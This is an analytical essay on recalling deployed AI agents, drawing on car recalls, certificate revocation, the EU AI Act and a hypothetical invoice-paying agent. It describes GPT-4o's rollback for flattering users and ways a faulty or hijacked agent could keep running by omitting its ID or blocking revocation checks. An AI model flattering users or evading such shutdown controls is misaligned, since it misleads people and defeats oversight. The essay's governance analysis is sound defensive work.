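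California refuses to renew a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall for excess pollution. On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for people injured by Takata airbags, asked every US state and territory to do the same when owners ignore a Takata airbag recall, and to check for the recalled airbags when a car changes owners. EconoTimes did not name any state that had adopted the idea.

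The main objection to making registration depend on recall repairs is fairness. Old cars tend to belong to people with less money, who may have no other way to get to work. An owner might also lose the right to drive because they couldn't read a recall letter in English. These are good reasons to offer towing, a loan car and a repair at home before threatening anyone's registration, but weaker reasons to leave a dangerous airbag in place, since it can kill a passenger who never saw the letter.

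### A recall notice for version 4.2

The purchasing agent could have the same problems if its developer had to ask each business to install a correction. The developer's records might list all 100,000 copies by number, but the contact for copy 83017 could be an employee who left last year. If another company has since bought the business, nobody there may know that the agent exists. An unexpected email asking a finance department to change its payment software also looks a lot like fraud.

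A notice from the business's bank would probably get more attention, as the states' letters did. The bank might also refuse payments from version 4.2 after a deadline, as Australia refused to register unrepaired cars. This would be fair only if the correction were already available, because otherwise genuine suppliers would go unpaid.

The bank could also help with a check that NHTSA can't make. If each payment request included a reliable version number, the bank could count how many of its customers' agents had moved to version 4.3. A regulator could compare the counts from several banks with the developer's figures. Agents that had stopped making payments would have to be counted separately, because a business might have deleted them or might restart them next month with the fault still there.

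## Recalls carried out by software update

In an over-the-air recall, the manufacturer sends new software to the car over a wireless network. At most, the owner has to park within reach of a signal and accept the installation, so reminders and deadlines matter less, and an outdated postal address no longer prevents the repair. This is the closest precedent for recalling AI agents, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers can also correct every copy without the customer's help.

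A connected car can help with a recall even when the repair needs a mechanic. NHTSA describes cars that show a recall notice on the screen at start-up and repeat it every seven days unless the driver dismisses it. If nobody has fixed the car after 90 days, the notices start again. The manufacturer can confirm that an on-screen notice arrived, which it can't do with an ordinary letter.

### Tesla's hood recall

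In 2024 Tesla recalled 1,849,638 cars because their software might not detect an unlatched hood, which can fly up while the car is moving and block the driver's view. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) contains the company's eight quarterly counts, four of which show how the update spread:

| Report | Cars remedied | Share of recalled cars |
|---|---|---|
| First, October 2024 | 1,662,188 | 89.9% |
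| Second, January 2025 | 1,807,953 | 97.7% |
| Fifth, October 2025 | 1,829,620 | 98.9% |
| Eighth, July 2026 | 1,836,632 | 99.3% |

Tesla filed the first report only a month after it began notifying owners. By the fifth report, it had fixed 98.9% of the cars. Major manufacturers' recalls average 61% at that stage, or 84% when no vehicle is more than three years old.

In July 2026, 13,006 of the 1.8 million recalled cars still lacked the update. Tesla listed none of the recalled cars as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable, although some had surely been wrecked in two years. The true completion rate is therefore probably a little above 99.3%. Other cars without the update may be parked where there is no signal, or belong to people who keep postponing the installation. Progress had also become very slow, with only 1,616 more cars updated in the last quarter. At that rate, the rest would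 take another two years.

If the purchasing agent's developer did equally well, about 700 of the 100,000 copies would still be running version 4.2.

### How common these recalls are

NHTSA counts the vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied wholly or partly by over-the-air update. The shares below are those counts divided by the agency's totals for all recalled vehicles.

| Year | Vehicles in over-the-air recalls | Share of all recalled vehicles |
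|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,964,505 | 7% |
| 2022 | 5,226,126 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,681,425 | 8% |
| 2024 | 6,789,628 | 23% |
| 2025 | 4,404,887 | 15% |

The number of vehicles recalled for a software update more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, but it varies widely from year to year because a few large recalls dominate each year's total. Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of these vehicles in 2024 and 0.7 million in 2025, when Ford accounted for 2.4 million.

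The 2025 total also seems to count many cars twice. Volvo accounts for 837,771 of the total, slightly more than double the 413,151 cars it recalled in the spring and again in December for the same problem.

Most software recalls still require a workshop visit. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, an analysis by a consultant who advises carmakers on software, counts 232 software recalls in 2025, of which only 42 offered an over-the-air remedy.

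### Updates that didn't fix the fault

A completion rate shows how many cars have received a remedy, but not whether the remedy works. In April 2025, Volvo recalled cars because the rear-view camera image might not appear when the driver reversed. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026), Volvo had remedied 381,641 of the 413,151 cars by January 2026, a completion rate of 92.6% excluding 822 cars no longer in use.

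By then Volvo had decided that the cars needed different software. It had begun investigating customers' complaints about the camera on 7 July 2025, ten days after it started notifying owners of the recall, and finished on 19 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026), the defect report for the replacement recall, covers the same 413,151 cars. It requires the new remedy even for cars that had received the old one, so the completion rate for the fault fell from more than 90% to zero.

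Volvo continued to install the old software during the investigation, and its count of remedied cars rose by about 246,000 between the July and January reports. Continuing the installations may have been reasonable if the software helped some drivers, but anyone following the quarterly figures would have thought the recall was going well. In February 2026 Volvo updated its notice to dealers (Volvo Cars, 2025) to say that the final software was available.

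Polestar, which gets its camera software from Volvo, needed three recalls. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V615* (2026), the first customer complained in March 2021, but Polestar didn't recall the cars until June 2024, after NHTSA had asked about the problem. Six days after Polestar notified owners, NHTSA asked about five more complaints, and in February 2025 it asked about another 13.

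Polestar began a second recall that April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-280* (2025) describes the fault as a loss of synchronisation between the camera and the car's central screen. The earlier software opened the connection between them only when the driver needed the picture. The new version kept it open all the time and reset the part that receives the video if an error occurred, instead of only displaying a message.

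The new software didn't solve the problem either. In July 2025 NHTSA formally asked Polestar for information about whether its recalls had worked. In September the company concluded that both remedies had been ineffective and decided on a third recall. It planned to send out the next version in the week of 20 April 2026, more than five years after the first complaint.

The reported counts show little sign of any of this:

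| Recall | Cars | Last reported count of remedied cars | Next recall for the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo 25V282 | 413,151 | 381,641 (January 2026) | 25V908, December 2025 |
| Polestar 24V477 | 25,825 | 25,825 (July 2025) | 25V280, April 2025 |
| Polestar 25V280 | 27,816 | 24,700 (April 2026) | 25V615, September 2025 |

In each case the company was still reporting progress on one recall after it had begun another. The only recall reported as 100% complete used a remedy that Polestar later judged ineffective, and that figure is doubtful. In April 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V477* (2025), Polestar listed 724 of the cars as unreachable and 12 as scrapped, stolen or exported. Three months later it listed none in either group and reported every car as remedied. Polestar may have marked the recall complete because the next one covered the same cars.

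The count for Polestar's second recall rose from 22,742 in October 2025 to 24,700 in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V280* (2026), although the company had rejected that remedy in September. Owners who checked only their service records would have had good reason to think their cars were safe.

The Polestar failures became known because drivers kept complaining and NHTSA asked how their complaints related to the recall. An investigator can compare the VIN in a complaint with the list of updated cars to see whether the fault persisted after the update. A complaint about the purchasing agent would need to show that copy 83017 was already running version 4.3 when it paid a forged invoice.

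It is hard to say how often software remedies fail. AutoSoftToday reports that 31 of the 232 software recalls in 2025, or 13%, needed rework, but the same article attributes 45 repeat recalls to Ford alone, so its counts are rough at best. Updates can also introduce new faults, and a company that updates every car at once can give them all the same one. The article reports that new anti-lock brake software Ford sent to its electric Mustang Mach-E caused some cars to lose power brake assistance.

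NHTSA classifies repeat recalls and recalls whose remedy involves an over-the-air update as high-risk for monitoring purposes. A high completion rate therefore doesn't exempt these recalls from closer attention.

### When one company owns every car

Waymo, the robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, owns all its cars, so it doesn't have to persuade owners to act on a recall. Its December 2025 recall over school buses was its fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Four more followed in 2026.

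| Recall | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | New software already in every affected car |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on driving in bad weather and new maps, with a final remedy still to come |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones and continued at speed | Temporary limits, then new software |
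| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and continued driving | None ready at the time; cars kept off freeways |
| November 2026 | Didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Update reportedly already installed |

Waymo can identify affected cars more precisely than an ordinary carmaker or a robot registry can. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that for the flooding recall, the company checked which software each car had and whether it could drive without a person.

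Owning the fleet also makes the repair fast. On 8 June 2026, an internal safety board at Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company began sending out the new software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, three weeks after the decision. The recall affected 3,871 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026).

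Waymo can also reduce the danger before it has a fix. For the flooding fault, it tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could drive. All affected cars had the new limits by 20 April, before the company filed its May report. A carmaker can't do this with cars it has sold. It can advise owners not to drive them, but they may ignore the advice.

A recall of a fleet like this can therefore change what the cars are allowed to do while they keep carrying passengers. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be the block on payments to new bank accounts suggested earlier, which is less drastic than withdrawing the model.

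### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault. Waymo had already installed the update for police signals, according to a report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

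*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

The fault closely resembles the one that Waymo recalled its cars for in June. Waymo had updated every car by 29 June, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes after that. The June software may not have worked well enough, or the new cases may have been of a different kind. The June measures included changes to help the cars avoid construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance, which would help little when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

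Days before the recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, so keeping them off was not only Waymo's decision. The department said three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". California could act quickly because it controls where driverless cars may operate. The ban took effect without a remedy, a list of VINs or an order from NHTSA.

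### What a formal recall adds

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the school-bus recall. The filing didn't change how any car drove, but if Waymo had treated the fix as a routine update, a parent in a city where the service was about to start might never have heard of the problem.

A recall filing puts the defect, the number of vehicles and the planned remedy on the public record, so outsiders can compare recalls. Without the June and November filings, few people would know that Waymo had to correct its cars' behaviour around freeway closures twice in five months. Most of what is known about Polestar's failed updates also comes from recall filings.

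NHTSA reviews the filings and asks for missing information. After the flooding recall, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo that limits on driving weren't enough for a complete report and required an amended one describing the final remedy. It also reminded Waymo, the only owner of the recalled vehicles, to submit a draft owner letter. When Volvo replaced its camera recall, NHTSA asked for the missing chronology of how the company had discovered the defect.

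NHTSA can also ask about events that a company hasn't reported. In early December 2025, it sent Waymo questions about school buses (Brady 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other similar incidents. It asked Waymo to document them by 20 January 2026, about six weeks after the company reported that all its cars had the update.

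The review is limited because NHTSA relies on companies' own totals for these recalls too. An independent check would need access to the systems that record each car's software, or tests on a sample of cars.

Most AI agents have no equivalent of this filing, so a developer could replace version 4.2 overnight and leave no public record of the forged-invoice fault.

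## Stopping or replacing a deployed AI agent

If the purchasing agent's developer replaced version 4.2 with version 4.3 overnight, EU law would probably treat the change as a correction rather than a recall. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines a recall as returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Withdrawing version 4.2 would therefore end new sales, but the 100,000 copies already in use would continue to pay invoices.

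### What EU law requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and tell the authorities what was wrong and what it has done. The article doesn't require providers to report how many copies they have corrected, so authorities won't automatically get the kind of counts that US carmakers file every quarter.

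The duty doesn't apply yet. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it and other high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers change agents so often that few would stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives developers a reason to delay major improvements.

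National authorities have a separate power under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If an authority finds that a system is both risky and in breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. This power applies from August 2026, well before most of the rules that a recruitment agent could break take effect.

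Neither article is likely to cover the purchasing agent. It isn't a high-risk system, and Article 79 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Losing money to forged invoices isn't obviously one of these.

The 2026 amendments also make it easier to check corrections to systems that the AI Office supervises. The office can demand access to a system, order the company to keep relevant data, and inspect its premises and records. A company that doesn't carry out an ordered correction can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. With access to deployment records, inspectors could count the corrected copies themselves, which NHTSA can't do for cars.

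The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission its power over general-purpose models. Before the Commission uses that power, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. But Article 3 defines recall only for systems, not for models. It is unclear whether recalling a model would also mean disabling the products other companies have built on it.

### Five ways to stop an agent

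Several organisations can stop an agent or limit what it does, but none can reach every copy. The times below are rough estimates and cover only the technical step, after someone has decided to act.

| Measure | Who can take it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove the hosted model | The company that runs the model | Hours to about a day | Copies on other people's machines |
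| Close the customer's account | The developer or deployer | Minutes | The agent, if its owner connects it to another model |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The issuer | Minutes to months, depending on how services check | The agent itself, and its dealings with services that don't check |
| Refuse the agent's requests | Each bank, shop or website | Minutes | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
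| Cut off its computing | The cloud company or the machine's owner | Minutes | Copies and subagents on other machines |

Changing the hosted model reaches the most copies at once, but it only helps if the fault is in the model. If the fault is in version 4.2's invoice reader, the company that sells the agent has to fix it. Removing the model would stop the purchasing agent and every other product that uses the model, including those that work properly.

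Closing an account makes more sense when one customer's setup is at fault, but it could also shut down that customer's other agents. The customer might then connect the same instructions, memory and tools to a rival's model, much as Zhao and Zhao moved their test agent from Codex to Claude. If the fault was in one of the tools, such as an invoice reader, the agent would still have it after the move.

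If requests carry a reliable version number, a bank can refuse payments from version 4.2 as soon as it learns of the fault, without waiting for the developer. An agent could avoid the refusal by leaving out its ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that payment services could limit how often agents without an ID can make transactions, which would reduce the damage.

A cloud company can switch off a rented server, but this also stops everything else running there, and the company may not know which customers are running a particular version of an agent. When people run an agent themselves, on their own or rented hardware, a bank that wants it shut down may have no deployer to contact.

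*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that an organisation loses control as its agents deal with other organisations' agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can stop them all. On a shared platform, it depends on rules agreed by the members, and on the open internet there is no central authority. If a purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent start sending each other endless orders, either company can break the loop by stopping its own agent, but it can't stop the other agent from starting another loop with a different company.

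### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's correction of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how fast a company can replace a model on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

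Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users had the faulty model for up to five days, including about two days after OpenAI recognised the fault. Waymo's correction for construction zones took three weeks from the decision to the last car's update, but car updates may need more testing because a faulty one could kill someone.

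OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company didn't say how many of them used the faulty version, but even a fifth would outnumber the 67 million airbags in the Takata recall. Users didn't have to install anything to get the replacement.

OpenAI did less well at detecting the problem. Before the launch, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor way to detect the problem because people often enjoy flattery. A business that has paid a fraudster is much more likely to complain, though perhaps weeks later.

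The timeline comes from OpenAI itself. Users could notice that ChatGPT's tone had changed, but they couldn't confirm that every conversation had moved to the older model. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even small updates in future. If a fault were less noticeable, users would depend on that promise to learn that it had been corrected.

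### How browsers dealt with revoked certificates

Revoking an agent's credential works only if the revocation reaches the services that accept it, and the web has had the same problem for decades. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that web address. Anyone who steals the key may be able to impersonate the bank until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate earlier, but this protects users only if their browsers detect the revocation.

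*The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) describes how browsers were supposed to check for revoked certificates. At first, each certificate authority published a list of the certificates it had revoked, and browsers were meant to download the lists regularly. But a person may visit sites certified by many authorities in one day, so the browser would have needed every authority's list daily to stay reasonably safe. The lists also grew as more websites adopted encryption.

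The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which became a standard in 1999, let a browser check a single certificate instead. In practice, certificate authorities prepared their responses in advance to save money, and the ones Ristić surveyed issued responses valid for about seven days. A thief could therefore save a response from before the revocation and keep using the revoked certificate for up to a week.

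When a revocation check got no answer, most browsers carried on as if the certificate were good, a policy engineers call "soft-fail". ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on a Chrome engineer's blog, explains why. A hotel's wireless network may block everything except its login page until a guest logs in, which also blocks the check on that page's certificate. A certificate authority's servers could also break down, and a browser that insisted on an answer would then refuse every site that relied on them.

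Soft-fail made the check useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. An attacker who can intercept a connection to a bank can usually block the revocation check too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

Even successful checks took nearly a second on average, and each one revealed to the authority which website someone was visiting. Website operators could have avoided both problems by attaching a recent answer to their certificates, but popular web server software did this badly. Chrome and Safari also never supported a way to require the attached answer.

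Chrome stopped making most online revocation checks in 2012. Google instead compiles a list of important revocations, daily according to ImperialViolet (2014), and sends it to browsers through Chrome's update system. To defeat this, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check. Google keeps the list short by leaving out the many revocations made for purely administrative reasons.

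Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, shut down its online certificate status checks on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt didn't keep records of who visited which site, but it could have done so by accident or been forced to by a government. Cost was another reason, since the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

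The industry is now relying more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, decided to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. According to Helme, the limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that most of its certificates still last 90 days, but website owners can choose six-day ones. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, decided not to include the addresses for checking revocation in six-day certificates, because a stolen one soon expires anyway.

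### Credentials that expire within the hour

An issuer could do the same for the purchasing agent by giving each copy a credential that lasts an hour and renewing it automatically. To stop version 4.2, the issuer would refuse to renew its credentials. Every copy would lose its credential within an hour, and after half an hour on average if the copies renew at different times. Renewing 100,000 credentials every hour would take only about 28 requests a second, whereas Let's Encrypt's checking service handled more than 140,000 a second at its peak.

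But if the issuer's servers failed for more than an hour, all 100,000 agents would be unable to pay, including those already on version 4.3. Credentials that lasted a day would let agents keep paying through most failures, but a faulty agent could also keep paying for up to a day after the recall.

Banks could also check for revocation at each payment, and it is easier for them than for browsers to refuse to proceed without an answer. A bank makes the check over its own connection, which someone who has only emailed a forged invoice probably can't block. If the issuer doesn't respond, the bank can hold the payment and try again ten minutes later, while a person waiting for a web page would give up. Ristić likewise thinks strict online checks could survive in private systems where one party controls both ends of the connection.

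Soft-fail would be less of a problem in most recalls than it was on the web. It doesn't work against attackers who deliberately block the check, but a business with a faulty purchasing agent usually isn't trying to evade the recall. If 1% of checks failed by chance and the bank let those payments through, it would still stop 99% of the payments it should. A criminal controlling an agent could block the check, so in that case the bank needs to refuse the payment when it gets no answer.

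A regulator could also use renewals to check the developer's figures. If the developer reports that no copies of version 4.2 remain, but the issuer still receives 3,000 renewal requests an hour from agents reporting that version, either the developer's figure is wrong or the agents are misreporting their version. This check is useful only if the issuer is independent of the developer.

An issuer could renew an agent's credential but remove some permissions, such as permission to pay new accounts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a separate certificate that would permit an AI system to operate for a particular purpose. An authority could suspend the certificate after a serious incident, or attach conditions such as a human veto. This is one researcher's design, and suspension would stop an agent only if hospitals, insurers and other organisations checked its certificate.

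### The harm of stopping

Stopping a faulty agent can do more harm than leaving it running for a few hours. Suppose an agent has 100,000 copies, each copy pays 50 invoices a day, and one payment in 100,000 goes to a fraudster. Of the 5 million payments made each day, 50 would be fraudulent. Stopping every copy for a day would prevent those 50 but delay almost 5 million genuine payments.

Blocking only payments to new accounts could prevent nearly as much fraud as blocking all payments. If 1% of payments go to new accounts, the block would delay about 50,000 payments. It would still stop payment of most forged invoices, because they carry new bank details. It would not stop further payments to a fraudulent account that an agent had already paid.

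An abrupt stop can also leave work half finished. An agent that has paid 180 of the day's 300 invoices may not have recorded the last few payments, and its replacement could make them again. To avoid this, the developer could let each copy of the agent finish its current payment, save a record and pass the remaining invoices to a person. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, though, the developer should stop it immediately.

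Stopping an agent can affect businesses that never bought it. An unpaid supplier may hold back a delivery, and a factory may then run short of parts. Customers can also lose useful features when a developer returns to an older version. When OpenAI rolled back its faulty update, it also removed changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent information.

### What a recall can't undo

A recall can't bring back money that an agent has already sent. If the 50 fraudulent payments a day average €400, businesses lose €20,000 a day. They would lose €840,000 if it took six weeks for anyone to connect the complaints. A correction as fast as OpenAI's would add about €40,000 to that loss, and one that took 15 working days, the longest that Article 79 allows, would add €420,000. In this example, finding the fault three weeks earlier would save as much money as correcting it immediately instead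 of in three weeks.

A bank may recover some payments if the business questions them before the fraudster moves the money. There is nothing to recover if an agent has emailed confidential prices to a competitor or accepted a contract. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't reverse any decision a user had made on a flattering model's advice.

Replacing the software may not remove every effect of the old version from the agent itself. If version 4.2 stored a false bank account in the agent's memory, version 4.3 could keep paying it, so the developer would have to check each agent's stored information as well as its version number.

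### How many copies a recall would correct

The share of copies that a recall corrects depends heavily on who runs them. Suppose the developer hosts 70,000 of the 100,000 purchasing agents, registered customers run 20,000 on their own systems, and other people run 10,000 from downloaded copies. Assume the developer can correct 99% of the copies it hosts, about the share Tesla reached in its hood recall, and that registered customers, who must install the new version themselves, correct 62% of theirs, close to the average for recalled cars. The developer has no connection to the downloaded copies, so it corrects none of them.

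| Who runs the copies | Copies | Assumed reach | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 70,000 | 99% | 69,300 | 700 |
| Registered customers | 20,000 | 62% | 12,400 | 7,600 |
| People with downloaded copies | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 81.7% | 81,700 | 18,300 |

The developer hosts most of the copies but only 700 of the 18,300 that the recall misses, so correcting every copy it hosts would gain very little. If registered customers responded at 84%, the rate for owners of the newest cars, the recall would correct another 4,400 copies. Even if every registered customer responded, 10,700 faulty agents would still be running.

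Changing where the copies run makes a bigger difference. The next table keeps the same reach for each group and varies its size.

| Hosted by developer | Run by registered customers | Downloaded | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 91,600 | 8,400 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 85,400 | 14,600 |
| 70,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 81,700 | 18,300 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 71,800 | 28,200 |
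| 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 |

The share of downloaded copies has the largest effect on how many copies a recall corrects. For every 10,000 copies that move from the developer's servers to private downloads, the recall corrects 9,900 fewer, compared with 3,700 fewer if they move to registered customers.

The total also doesn't show how much the timing varies. The developer might correct its 69,300 copies within a day or two, but the 62% for cars comes from about 15 months of letters and repairs. Registered businesses might respond faster because their own money is at risk, or slower because several departments must approve new payment software before it is installed.

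Copies also differ in how much risk they carry. Companies that run the agent on their own systems may be larger than the rest. If each of their copies made five times as many payments as each of the others, the recall would still correct 81.7% of copies, but those copies would handle only 73% of the payments. A regulator would need to know both the number of copies and the volume of payments to judge how much danger remained.

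The developer can send reminders to registered customers, and the customers' banks can set deadlines. But the developer can't remind the people who run the 10,000 downloaded copies, because it doesn't know who they are.

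## Agents that no registry covers

Besides downloaded copies, a recall would miss agents that organisations have forgotten they run, agents in countries where the registry has no authority, and agents that their operators hide. A legal duty to register would close some of these gaps much better than others.

| Why the registry has no entry | What a duty to register would do |
|---|---|
| The organisation has forgotten the agent | Give the organisation a reason to search, since a regulator could fine it |
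| Someone runs the agent from an open-weight model | Reach businesses and hosting companies, but few private users |
| The operator is abroad | Reach operators with customers or assets in the country |
| The operator is hiding the agent | Almost nothing |

### Agents that nobody remembers

An agent that runs on a schedule can keep running after the reason for starting it is gone. Suppose an employee sets up a copy of the purchasing agent to pay a courier's invoices every Friday, then leaves the business. A year later nobody there knows about the agent, but it can still spend the business's money.

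*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations discovered that they were running unapproved agents, while only about a fifth had a set way to retire an agent. The paper advises treating the figures as rough because the survey came from a vendor of control tools.

The original is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The alliance, a computer security non-profit, collected 418 responses from IT and security staff in January. According to its announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Token Security sells software that finds and controls agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agents they can't see.

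The original wording is also milder than the paraphrase. In the past year, the 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% had done so more than once. A manager may have approved an agent that the security team didn't know about. The survey is good evidence that companies lose track of agents, though only weak evidence of how many.

In a blog post about the survey, Token Security (2026) reports that 52% of companies had a defined process for creating agents and 21% had a formal one for retiring them. At least 31% therefore had a process for creating agents but no formal one for retiring them.

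### How to retire an agent

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by the owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date on which the agent would stop unless someone renewed it. The courier agent's entry might be "pays the Friday courier, up to €500 a week, until 30 June". When the employee left, the business would have to name a new owner, who would notice when the renewal came due in June that the courier contract had ended.

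Expiry dates can cause their own problems. An agent that pays wages might stop while its owner is on holiday, so the system should warn a second person some weeks ahead. Owners may also renew every agent without reviewing it, particularly if they have 200 of them.

Retiring an agent means deleting the program and cancelling each of its credentials at the service that issued it. The courier agent may hold a token for the bank, a password for the email account and a key for the model's servers. If the business deletes the agent but leaves the bank token valid, anyone who finds the token in an old backup can use it. Any subagents' credentials need cancelling too. This is harder when several agents share one key, because cancelling the key stops them all.

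The registry should keep a retired agent's entry and mark it as retired. A fault discovered in March may have affected payments the agent made in January, and the business still needs to check them.

A business can't register an agent it has forgotten, but the threat of a fine would give it a reason to look for one. Its bank might find the agent faster. Once a year, the bank could send each business a list of every program that can access its accounts, and cut off any that the business didn't confirm.

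### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download and run. Once downloaded, it works without the publisher's servers, so the publisher can't disable it by closing an account or send it an update.

A publisher that finds a fault in a model can remove the file from its website, release a corrected version and warn the public. These steps may prevent new downloads of the faulty file, although other websites often host copies. They don't change copies that people have already downloaded. The publisher also can't count the affected agents, since a company may download the model once and start a thousand agents with it.

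Users also alter the models. Fine-tuning changes the file's hash, so a search for the original hash would miss the altered copy even if it had inherited the fault. The usual kinds of supervision don't work for these models either. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to place independent supervisors inside AI companies, but concede that once a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place one.

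Registration could still reach some of these copies. Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can replace the file on its own servers. A business that sells a product built on such a model could list the model as a component in its registry entry, and would then receive the notice. Those left out would mostly be people who run a model on their own machines for their own purposes.

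Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which run only on servers their developers control or approve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January at four months.

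Suppose a developer finds that its newest closed model is dangerously good at fraud and withdraws it. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about three months, one with similar overall ability will probably be available within that time, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. It may not have the same faults, since models with equal scores can have quite different weaknesses.

### Agents run from abroad or in hiding

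The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative there. This gives regulators someone to contact and, if necessary, fine. Regulators have much less power over a person in another country whose agent only visits European websites. A wider law wouldn't help much if the operator has no staff, customers or money in Europe.

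Countries could accept each other's agent codes, as police accept foreign number plates. With a shared format alone, a bank in Tallinn checking a code issued in Beijing would learn only which country to ask. The countries would also need to agree on who answers the bank and how quickly.

Operators who intend to break the law will not register, even if the law requires it, just as smugglers do not fit their drones with the transmitters that drone rules require.

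### Making identification a condition of access

The main answer to all these gaps is to make agents identify themselves when they make a request. Banks, online platforms and websites would limit or refuse requests from agents that don't. A bank, for example, can refuse an agent's payment request without knowing where the agent runs or who published its model.

Chan and colleagues argue that several groups have reasons to ask for IDs. Governments want to investigate fraud, services want to stop abuse, and businesses want to know whom they are dealing with. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before large transactions, and a telephone company could ask for one before letting an agent make calls.

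The service itself has to check for IDs. If a bank required them only in the connecting software it gives to agents, anyone could write other software that skipped the check. The limits that Chan and colleagues suggest for users without an ID would mainly affect agents, since people act more slowly. If a bank allowed ten payments a day without an ID, few households would notice, but an unidentified purchasing agent with 50 invoices to pay would leave 40 unpaid that day. Its owner would then have a good reason to register it. A criminal might open five accounts instead, so the bank would also have to check who was opening them.
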